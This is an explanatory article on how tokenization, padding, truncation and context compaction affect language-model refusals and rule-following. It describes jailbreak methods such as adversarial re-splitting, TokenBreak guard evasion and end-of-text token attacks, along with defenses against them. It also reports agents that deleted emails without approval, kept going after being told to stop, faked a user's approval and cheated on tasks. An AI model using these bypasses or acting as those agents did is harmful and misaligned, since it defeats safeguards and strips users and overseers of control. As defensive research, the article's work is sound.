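Zhan and colleagues split a forged control token into ordinary tokens, which can change how a model responds to the same characters. How ordinary words are split matters too. Models are trained almost entirely on the canonical split of each text, so any other split is a format mismatch.

### Counting the splits of one word

Take a toy vocabulary of nine tokens: the letters "s", "e", "a" and "t", and the longer pieces "se", "at", "sea", "eat" and "seat". To count the ways of writing "seat", sort them by their last token:

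| Last token | Possible splits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| seat | seat | 1 |
| eat | s + eat | 1 |
| at | se + at, s + e + at | 2 |
| t | sea + t, se + a + t, s + e + a + t | 3 |

If each word in a ten-word sentence can be split in seven ways, the sentence has 7¹⁰ possible token sequences, or about 282 million, and only one of them is canonical. Tokenizers don't always split words as a person would expect. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary.

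### Refusals under a different split

The penguin example comes from *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025). The researchers first tested whether models understand other splits by giving 15 multiple-choice questions to small versions of Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the canonical one, so the models still understood many sequences unlike those in their training.

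The researchers then used an automated search to choose how to split harmful requests into tokens, without changing the text. GPT-4o-mini rated 32 responses to each request from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives attack success rates for the canonical split and the chosen one.

| Test set | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 requests) | 1.1% → 23.7% | 0.6% → 6.1% | 0.3% → 10.8% |
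| Malicious (100) | 5.1% → 39.4% | 0.1% → 1.4% | 0.9% → 9.0% |
| Masterkey (45) | 9.7% → 27.2% | 7.4% → 11.5% | 8.5% → 13.4% |

Re-splitting was the most effective single attack on Llama 3. On Gemma 2 it was much weaker than AutoDAN, which adds text around the request and succeeded 49.3% of the time on AdvBench. With the splits chosen for Llama 3, the guard model Llama Guard also missed 16.2% of AdvBench requests, up from 3.3%.

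Geh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the amount of training. Pretraining uses so much text that a model learns to recover meaning from many combinations of word fragments. Safety training uses far less, all of it in canonical tokens, so the model may understand a harmful request split into other tokens but fail to refuse it. The researchers suggest that a complete solution might require safety training during pretraining, but later fine-tuning experiments make that look less necessary.

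### Who can choose the split

To control how a request is split, an attacker has to submit token numbers instead of text. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and so can customers of a service that accepts token numbers. Random splits can be enough. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split a harmful request at random into 21 to 40 more tokens than the canonical split. OLMo-2-7B gave an unsafe answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with none when the request was split canonically.

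A service that accepts only text is largely protected because its own tokenizer chooses the split. An attacker may have found another token sequence for "seat", but the service receives only the four letters and encodes them in the canonical way. A service that has to accept token numbers can get the same protection by decoding them and re-encoding the text. This can lose information because different token numbers sometimes decode to the same string. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

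The protection is incomplete because anyone can change the tokens by misspelling a word. Eight random character substitutions raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 0% to 19.5%. The substitutions changed the text as well as the tokens, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of token boundaries.

### What a single split changes

Wolf and colleagues measured how much one split alters a model's predictions, using the base version of OLMo-2-7B. Let c be the canonical sequence for a sentence, cᵢ the same sequence with one token split in two, and y a fixed continuation. The effect of the split is

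Δᵢ = log p(y | c) − log p(y | cᵢ)

so a positive value means that the split makes the continuation less likely. They tried all 526 possible splits in 20 sentences. The median effect was 0.11, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%, and 39.2% of the splits raised it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence gave 4.02, making the continuation about 56 times less likely.

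Such cases are hard to predict. Seven features of a split, including word frequency and token length, explained only 21% of the variation in Δᵢ, even together with which sentence the split was in. When the researchers made up to 20 random splits in a sentence, the damage depended more on the sentence than on which tokens they split. A host therefore can't protect a model by listing a few dangerous splits.

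### Why training should re-split only the prompt

One remedy is to train the model on many splits of the same text. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about where to put them. Suppose that a trainer gives each text X a random split T, with probability q(T | X). If the model has to predict the re-split text, its average loss is

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q)] + E[KL(q ‖ P)]

The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself, regardless of how it is split into tokens. H(q) is the *entropy* of the random choice of split, a measure of its unpredictability. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities for the splits are from q. It is never negative, so even a perfect model has an extra loss of at least H(q). If the trainer chooses among the seven splits of "seat" with equal probability, the minimum extra loss for that word is log 7, or about 1.95. To reach that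 minimum, the model has to learn to produce all seven splits with equal probability.

The second proposition covers a prompt Z with a random split T and an answer X that keeps its canonical tokens c(X). The lowest possible loss is then

min E[−log P(c(X) | T)] = H(X | Z)

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt's text. Ordinary training has the same minimum. The trainer picks the split by looking only at the prompt, so the split contains no information about the answer, and the right answer is the same for every split.

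StochasTok, a method that re-splits both the prompt and the answer, lowered the attack success rate to 4.5% at its strongest setting, but 42% of the tokens the model then wrote were non-canonical. When only the prompt was re-split, that share stayed below 0.1%.

### Consistency training

In *consistency training*, a frozen copy of the model is given each prompt in its canonical tokenization, and a second copy is trained to respond the same way when that prompt is split into tokens differently. The method requires no safety labels because the original model's behaviour is the training target.

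For each prompt, Wolf and colleagues drew eight random splits, which had 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical version on average. In the main variant, they measured the difference between the two copies' next-token probabilities along a sample answer. The loss was

L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) ÷ 3

where d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the eight other splits. The first term holds the model's normal behaviour in place. They trained on a mixture of harmless instructions and 320 AdvBench requests, then ran Geh and colleagues' attack on 200 other AdvBench requests.

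| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success rate | Refusals of safe but suspicious-looking requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Both kinds of prompt, canonical tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Harmless prompts only, re-split | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Both kinds of prompt, re-split | 2.0% | 6.8% |

Training on re-split harmless prompts lowered the rate only from 40.0% to 31.5%, about as much as training with no re-splitting. Adding harmful prompts lowered it to 2.0%. The splits also had to be drastic, since the rate was 16.5% with a sampler that increased the number of tokens by only 28%.

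Extra splits of the same prompts did not replace a variety of prompts. When Wolf and colleagues cut the number of different prompts to an eighth on Llama-3.2-3B and made up the difference with extra splits, the attack success rate was 20.6%, compared with 2.2% for the full set.

Wolf and colleagues first reported a baseline of 56.5%, using the attack's published code. For OLMo models, that code generated responses without an assistant turn and left a line break out of the chat template during the search. After they corrected the template and repeated every attack, the baseline was 40.0%. Geh and colleagues' figures for OLMo 2 may contain the same error. The corrected rates may still be somewhat high, because Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and a hand check found that only 39 of 56 earlier responses it had marked as unsafe gave harmful help.

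Accuracy fell moderately on OLMo-2-7B and much more on two smaller models. The table shows the main variant of consistency training, with changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is for BEAST, an attack that appends optimised text to the request.

| Model | Re-splitting attack | General knowledge | School mathematics | Following instructions | Appended-text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
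| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 | 65.5% → 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | 41.0% → 22.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 | 46.5% → 73.5% |

On two of the three models, the training made the appended-text attack more effective. Another variant, which matches the two copies' hidden states at the template's last token, made both attacks less effective on all three models but lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points. A developer would have to test any version of this training against other attacks and on ordinary tasks before using it. For a company that serves a model only through text, re-encoding stops the re-splitting attack with much less effort.

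### What the probes found

Wolf and colleagues trained a probe on the original OLMo-2-7B to separate harmful from harmless requests at the template's last token, where the refusal direction forms. A second probe identified the topic of each harmful request. They then applied both probes to 63 other harmful requests.

| Split of the request | Recognised as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
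| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits weakened both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The attack weakened the refusal signal much further but weakened the topic signal no more than random splits did, so the model could still tell what the request was about. Adding the refusal direction back to the hidden states made the model refuse 78.7% of the attacked requests it had answered unsafely, so the mechanism for refusing was still intact. This would be too crude as a defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

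After consistency training on both harmful and harmless prompts, the original probe classified 92.1% of attacked requests as harmful. After training on harmless prompts alone, it classified 33.3% as harmful, barely more than before. Training on harmless prompts alone had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final hidden states for re-split and canonical harmful requests, but the remaining difference still affected refusal.

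The probes read only the template's last token, so they can't show whether the separate harmfulness signal at the request's last token also survives re-splitting. That signal survived harmless fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' study.

### Altered words and guard models

An attacker who can send only text can still exploit token boundaries if a guard model screens the messages. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes small changes to words that alter how the guard's tokenizer splits them. A harmful message changed this way can pass the guard and still work on the main model, which interprets the altered words correctly.

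WordPiece, a tokenizer common in small classifiers, works from left to right and takes the longest matching token each time. If the toy vocabulary also contains the token "as", and a stray "a" is added before "seat", WordPiece splits "aseat" into "as" and "eat", and the token "seat" is lost. A Unigram tokenizer compares splits of the whole string and picks the most probable one, so it can keep "seat" and separate the stray "a".

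A different kind of filter, *Broken-Token* (2025), measures the average number of characters per token, because disguised text tends to break into many short tokens. It should work best on heavily disguised messages, since one added letter in a long message would hardly change the average.

### Re-encoding during reinforcement learning

Token boundaries can also change by accident during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes sample answers, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens of good answers more likely. The serving software often passes those answers to the trainer as text. If the model wrote "T" followed by "he", the trainer may encode the text as the single token "The" and adjust the probability of a token that the model never chose.

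vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the problem its name. *T1* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, defines it compactly. Drift occurs whenever encode(decode(t)) ≠ t for a token sequence t. The usual remedy is to keep the original numbers, a principle that LMSYS (2026) calls "Token-In-Token-Out" and Hugging Face reduces to a rule against re-encoding anything the software has decoded. The training system *ProRL Agent* (2026) follows it by keeping the numbers of the model's earlier turns and encoding only new messages, such as tool results.

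Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured what happens without this precaution. They computed one training update from a batch of answers in their original tokens and another from the same answers with some tokens split. They compared the distance between these updates with the distance between updates from two different batches:

R = distance after re-splitting ÷ distance after changing the batch

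For a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update more than half as far as using entirely different answers would have (R = 0.556). Splitting an early token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting a late one.

When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded answers from four models, at most 5.2% of the answers and 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers to school mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens in the answers for one model of each pair. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero even though the share of split tokens was more than 100 times the highest share changed by re-encoding.

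This drift has no measured effect on safety so far, but Dong and Qin tracked updates and accuracy, not refusals. There is some reason to check, because early tokens have greater influence and refusals depend heavily on a reply's opening words. However, the drift is naturally rare, so any effect from token boundaries alone would probably be small. Drift that also changes the text may matter more. In the cases Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying the chat template changed the text in four of six conversations, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine.

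A model's earlier turns can contain non-canonical tokens, so the training rule seems to conflict with the advice to re-encode everything a customer sends. A host can follow both if it stores the token IDs of the model's turns itself, encodes text from users and tools once on arrival, and never accepts token IDs from a customer for the model's turns.

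## Padding, truncation and summarised context

A server can encode every message correctly and still give the model too much text or too little. Padding that the server fails to mask adds tokens that aren't part of any message. Truncation and compaction remove tokens, sometimes including the instructions that limit what the model may do.

### How the mask hides padding

Servers batch texts so that a GPU can process them in parallel. BentoML's handbook on serving models gives the example of a batch with texts of 1,024, 1,000, 50 and 20 tokens. Bringing them all to 1,024 takes 2,002 padding tokens, nearly half the batch. *Left padding* puts the padding tokens before the text, and *right padding* puts them after.

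When a model processes a token, it gives each token j that it can attend to a score sⱼ, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ + Mⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sₖ + Mₖ)

The attention mask sets Mⱼ to 0 if token j is real and to −∞ if it is padding. Since exp(−∞) is 0, masked padding gets no attention weight. If the mask is missing, every Mⱼ is 0 and each padding token gets some weight, because exp of a finite number is never zero.

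Suppose a prompt has two real tokens with scores of 2 and 1, and each padding token has a score of 0:

| Padding | First real token | Second real token | All padding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount, masked | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 8 tokens, unmasked | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 128 tokens, unmasked | 5% | 2% | 93% |

Actual prompts have more real tokens, and a trained model may give padding much lower scores, so the damage differs between models. But it grows with the amount of padding, so it is worst for the shortest requests in a batch.

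Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* shows that unmasked padding can change the output of BERT, a small text classifier. For a text of one token, the model's two output scores are −0.1008 and −0.4061. Adding five masked padding tokens leaves the scores the same, but without the mask they become 0.1317 and −0.1683, and the program gives no error message.

### Common padding errors

The simplest error is to leave out the attention mask. A reply in the forum thread *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?* explains that most models can't identify which token is padding, so the default mask is all ones. Hugging Face's text-generation function tries to infer a missing mask, but the company still recommends passing one. Even a correct mask may not be enough. Lightrun reproduces a bug report about DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for running large models, in which a user passed the correct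 mask and the output still changed when the text had padding.

Right padding causes generation errors even with a correct mask. To choose the next token, Hugging Face's generation code reads the model's output at the last position in each row. In *The effect of padding_side*, a user debugged the code and found that with right padding, the last position of a shorter text holds a padding token. The mask stops other tokens from attending to the padding, but it doesn't change where the code reads the output. A chat model's answer therefore no longer starts from the template's last token, where the refusal signal forms.

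The mistake is easy to make because right padding is normal in fine-tuning, where the padding comes after the text, so no real token can attend to it, and the trainer ignores the model's predictions at those positions. A team that reuses its fine-tuning settings for generation will pad on the wrong side. Hugging Face's tokenizers also pad on the right by default. A 2026 code change, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, makes the library's text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically, but programs that call the tokenizer directly still have to set left padding.

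The choice of padding token can also cause problems. Many models have no padding token, so developers often reuse the end-of-text token. This is harmless as long as padding is identified from the actual lengths of the texts. Software that builds the attention mask by searching for the padding token will also hide genuine end-of-text tokens, which in some chat formats close the assistant's earlier turns. Similarly, a trainer that skips every padding token when it computes the loss will skip the genuine end-of-text tokens too, so the model may not learn when to stop.

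Many serving programs avoid padding by storing texts of different lengths together and recording where each one starts. Padding errors are therefore most likely in evaluation scripts, home-made servers and fine-tuning code. Training without padding joins several examples into one long sequence, and the model could treat one example as the beginning of the next unless the boundaries are marked. Position numbers usually mark them, but some newer designs, including Qwen3.5, do not use those numbers. Hugging Face tells users of these models to supply the boundaries explicitly.

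### Refusals with unmasked padding

*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) imitated a missing mask by putting up to 128 padding tokens before a prompt and marking them as real. The paper tested ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and measured how far the padding moved their hidden states.

Older and smaller models did worst. Both Llama-2 models and Qwen-1.8B produced much worse text with as few as four padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave an empty answer with eight padding tokens and strings of unrelated words and digits with 16 or more. The Gemma models' hidden states hardly changed, and their answers stayed good.

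The safety test used 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused them with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but the attack success rate reached 77.5% with 128 padding tokens. In BentoML's example batch, even the 50-token text would get 974 padding tokens.

This short workshop paper gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B only. Gemma's stable hidden states suggest that its refusals might hold, but Himelstein and colleagues reported no test of this. The judge was Llama Guard 3, which often flagged broken text as harmful in Gu and colleagues' study of missing templates. Some of the 77.5% could be broken text too, although Llama-3.1-8B stayed coherent with far more padding than Llama-2 did.

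An earlier study, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), tested deliberate attacks on more models by adding end-of-text tokens after 128 harmful questions from AdvBench. The study counted a response as harmful only if it contained no stock refusal and ChatGPT judged that it answered the question.

| Model | Plain question | With end-of-text tokens |
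|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.8% | 68.8% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 0% | 71.1% |

The right-hand column overstates the effect of an accident because Yu and colleagues tried every number of tokens from 1 to 19 and counted a success if any worked. Five tokens could succeed on a question where six failed.

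In the experiments, the added tokens moved the hidden states of harmful questions towards those of harmless ones. The model's attention to the tokens was low, so it could still process the question and answer it. Of the various tokens combined with another attack on Gemma-2B, end-of-text tokens increased the attack's effectiveness most, while the model's own padding token reduced it.

A server that reuses the end-of-text token as padding and loses the attention mask would therefore fill its prompts with the token that worked best in Yu and colleagues' attack. The padding would come before the request, whereas the attack put the tokens after it, and neither study compares the two positions. Encoding users' text as ordinary tokens stops the deliberate attack but not this accident, because the server adds the padding itself.

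### What truncation removes

The effect of truncation depends on which end the software cuts. Consider a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, of which the host reserves 16,000 for the answer. That leaves 112,000 for the prompt, which contains, in this order:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System message | 2,000 |
| Tool definitions | 6,000 |
| Earlier conversation | 110,000 |
| Latest request and generation prompt | 1,000 |
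| Total | 119,000 |

Suppose a prompt is 7,000 tokens too long. Cutting the excess from the start removes the whole system message and most of the tool definitions. The model can still answer the latest request, so the user may not notice that every limit the operator set is gone. *transformers cheatsheet* says that the tokenizer's ordinary truncation setting cuts from the end instead. In this example, that removes the latest request, the generation prompt and 6,000 tokens of recent conversation. The model then usually gives a strange answer, which makes the fault easier to find.

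The safer choice is to keep the system message, tool definitions and latest request and remove the oldest 7,000 tokens of conversation. This protects the operator's limits but not the user's. If the user wrote "don't send anything without asking me" in the first message, truncation removes that instruction first.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how truncation affects rule-following in simulated office agents. Each agent received a rule early in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After some unrelated work, it was asked to do something that would break the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the software kept only the most recent messages, and in none when it also kept the oldest turn. Chen also tested a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages. The component dropped the rule every time, and the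 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in all 20 runs.

A guard model has its own length limit. Suppose a guard with a window of 8,000 tokens screens the 112,000-token prompt above. If its software keeps only the beginning, the guard reads about 7% of the text and never reaches the latest request. If it keeps only the end, the guard misses the earlier text that the request refers to. The guard may also split the same text into more tokens than the main model does, so a prompt that fits the guard's window by the main model's count can still be too long.

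The host can run the guard on overlapping sections instead. With 8,000-token sections that overlap by 1,000, the prompt takes 16 runs. This finds a harmful request wherever it is, as long as one section contains enough of it for the guard to recognise. It would miss a request split into distant parts that are each harmless on their own.

### An instruction lost from an inbox

After compaction, an agent works from the summary for the rest of the session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. In one set of experiments, summaries of 100,000-token conversations were on average 182 times shorter than the originals.

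The best-known case happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

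The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows that she messaged it every minute from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue later called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

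Yue attributes the deletions to compaction. This is plausible, but the post doesn't include the summary the agent was working from. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. The messages may not have reached the model while it was running a series of commands, or it may have read them and continued anyway.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by recreating the situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b an instruction much like Yue's and an inbox of 460 emails, which was long enough to trigger compaction at 100,000 tokens. They then continued each of 20 compacted sessions with five different phrases, such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

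The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions continued afterwards. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the other 75. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the experiment supports Yue's account of how such a failure can happen.

Repeating the instruction straight after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of them, the agent itself wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Keeping a rule in the prompt is therefore necessary but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

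### Which instructions summaries lose

Wang and colleagues then placed 15 kinds of user instruction in long chats, agent sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, and were more likely to keep instructions given near the end of a session. In one set of agent sessions, the best open model kept 36% of instructions from the first message and 80% of those from the last. Calling an instruction important or repeating it also helped, but neither ensured that the summary kept it.

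Results from real coding sessions are better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found 269 user instructions in 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Wang and colleagues had tested a harder case, with a single instruction at the start of a long and mostly unrelated conversation. Many of the instructions in the coding sessions also described the product's features, and summaries dropped only 6% of those. They dropped 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

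The pattern makes sense if a model writes its summary to help it finish the task. Finishing requires the instructions about what to build, but not the ones about what it must not touch. An agent can also look up the features in the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in more capable models that had to rebuild a program without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarising prompt included a request for constraints. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

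In these runs, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. The benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened earlier or later, so a team that checks only whether its agent still completes tasks would not notice that the rules were lost.

Chen's experiments link lost rules more directly to what agents do. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in the full conversation, but broke it in 30% of cases after the conversation was compacted once. GLM-5.1 stayed at 0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%. In the compacted conversations that were judged for whether the rule survived, agents broke it in none of the 90 cases where it did and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

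How often agents broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, three agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of cases. When GLM-5.1 itself acted on a summary by DeepSeek, it broke rules in 53% of cases. A company that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries should therefore test that model too.

Models still made most of the refusals they learned in safety training after compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that only a particular company would have, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A model can follow what it learned in training without reading the rule, so a standard test with obviously harmful requests would greatly understate the risk that compaction poses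 to a company's own rules.

The location of the rule also made a large difference. Compaction usually leaves the system message alone, and rules placed there remained fully effective. Violations were 50 points higher when the same rules came in a user's message, 45 points higher when they came from the agent's stored memory and 33 points higher when they came from a tool.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

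Chen tried storing the rules separately and adding them back after every compaction, as did Wang and colleagues. Chen's version copies each rule word for word, which takes about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate check, three models still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the reminder did not make them refuse too much.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and list the lasting instructions. The list contained 90% to 95% of them, and compliance on a two-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The small model was least reliable on instructions about actions, such as waiting for approval, and missed about 12% of them. Missing these can do the most damage, so an operator who knows a rule in advance should put it in the system message instead of relying on the model to find it.

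### Refusals in long conversations

A long conversation can also change a model's behaviour when nothing has been cut from it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested four models on harmful agent tasks surrounded by up to 200,000 tokens of filler, and in one case up to 800,000. The paper calls this filler "padding", but the model was meant to read it. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks.

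With random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting rate according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

A lower refusal rate did not mean that a model completed more harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it could no longer complete the harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and some of its additional refusals may have come from a failure to follow the task rather than from recognising harm. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle long inputs better, but the results show why evaluations should report refusal rates together with scores on harmless tasks.

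*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models still refuse an openly stated harmful request in a long context. They refuse much less often when they have to infer the aim from scattered fragments, and the drop often grows as the context gets longer. A guard model that reads one section at a time would face the same difficulty while seeing even less of the text.

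Length can't explain the failures after compaction, because compaction makes the prompt shorter. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent followed its instruction while the conversation grew to 100,000 tokens and broke it only after a short summary replaced the text. Chen tested the summary's effect more directly on GLM-5.1 by editing it. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen restored it. The model also never broke the rule in the uncompressed conversation, but that conversation was only 5,900 tokens long, so it provides little evidence about the effect of length.

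### Checks for each fault

A team can test padding by running a short prompt alone, then in a batch with a much longer one, and comparing the next-token probabilities. Tiny numerical differences are normal. The user who reported the DeepSpeed bug allowed a difference of 0.0002 in the raw scores and found one of 0.25. The test should include short harmful requests, because a model that refuses them one at a time may answer them in a batch.

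Two quick checks help find the cause. The number of ones in each row of the mask should equal the number of tokens in the unpadded prompt. A higher count means the model is reading padding, and a lower count means the mask is hiding real text. The last token in each row of the input should also be the template's last token. If it is padding, the padding is on the wrong side.

For truncation, the server should count the tokens in the finished prompt with the model's own tokenizer and check that they fit within the context limit minus the space reserved for the answer. If the prompt is too long, the server can remove whole turns, starting with the oldest, or return an error, but it should never cut the finished token sequence blindly. A test conversation slightly over the limit will show whether the system message, the latest request and the generation prompt all survive. To test a guard model,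 the team can put the same harmful request at the beginning, middle and end of a long harmless text.

A compaction test needs a rule that the model wouldn't follow by default, such as a spending limit. The tester states it early, fills the conversation with ordinary work, forces several compactions and then asks for something the rule forbids. The tester also makes the same request in the uncompacted conversation and in a short one without the rule, to see whether a failure comes from the lost text, the length or the model's normal behaviour. The tester should read the summaries too, since an agent may happen to comply even after a summary has dropped the rule.

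The software that carries out hard-to-undo actions should enforce the limits on them. Wang and colleagues' delete tool had no approval step, so the only protection was the model's memory of an instruction. Requiring the user's confirmation would have blocked the deletions in all 30 sessions, and in the 13 where the agent had just received a reminder. To avoid hundreds of separate confirmations, the agent could list the proposed deletions for the user to approve once, and the tool could block any others. Similarly, a stop command should end the agent's process directly instead of adding another message to the conversation.

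## Testing the system that is deployed

Because refusals depend on format, a safety score applies to the model together with its template, tokenizer, system prompt and host. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested.

The model's name alone doesn't identify that configuration. *DiFR* (2025) compares public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Two of the hosts that diverged most, Cerebras and DeepInfra, appeared to use an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

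*the name is not the model* describes a larger gap in refusals. In June 2026 its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. Both routes received the same system prompt, which pushed the model to comply. Eleven other models graded the answers, and the median harmful rate was 12% through Google and 57% through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's rate, counted by a simpler method, then fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days while the reported model version stayed the same. The test covered only one model and 100 prompts, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how common they are.

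### Tests in the wrong format

A test's format can also differ from the format used in deployment. Many safety tests use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark the answers. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. The multiple-choice form kept the answer options and told the model to reply with a single letter. The open form removed the options, which meant rewording 830 of the questions. Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 answers to the open form (10.1%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). Both models almost never refused when they had to give a letter. In that format, Llama answered the questions it had refused in most of its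 ten open attempts, and it was right about as often as on the other questions.

The researchers then estimated each model's most likely next token after every layer. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the usual first word of a refusal stayed near zero. On open questions, the probability of that word rose gradually, starting around layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen.

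Llama's hidden states showed the same contrast. Their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused, but only 0.035 to 0.038 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen's results pointed the same way but were weak and noisy.

The instruction to answer with one letter had far more effect than the multiple-choice options. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the first word of a refusal still had a probability of about 0.5 after the options were added. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05, whether it was in the system message or the user message. This makes sense if refusal depends on how the answer starts, because the instruction tells the model to start with a letter.

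To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Refusal was still unlikely in Llama and did not return at all in Qwen, so this suppression seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

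A WMDP score therefore measures whether a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether the model would withhold it. The score helps a developer decide how much protection the model needs. The missing refusals are also less alarming than they sound, because picking one of four options helps a user much less than a written explanation would.

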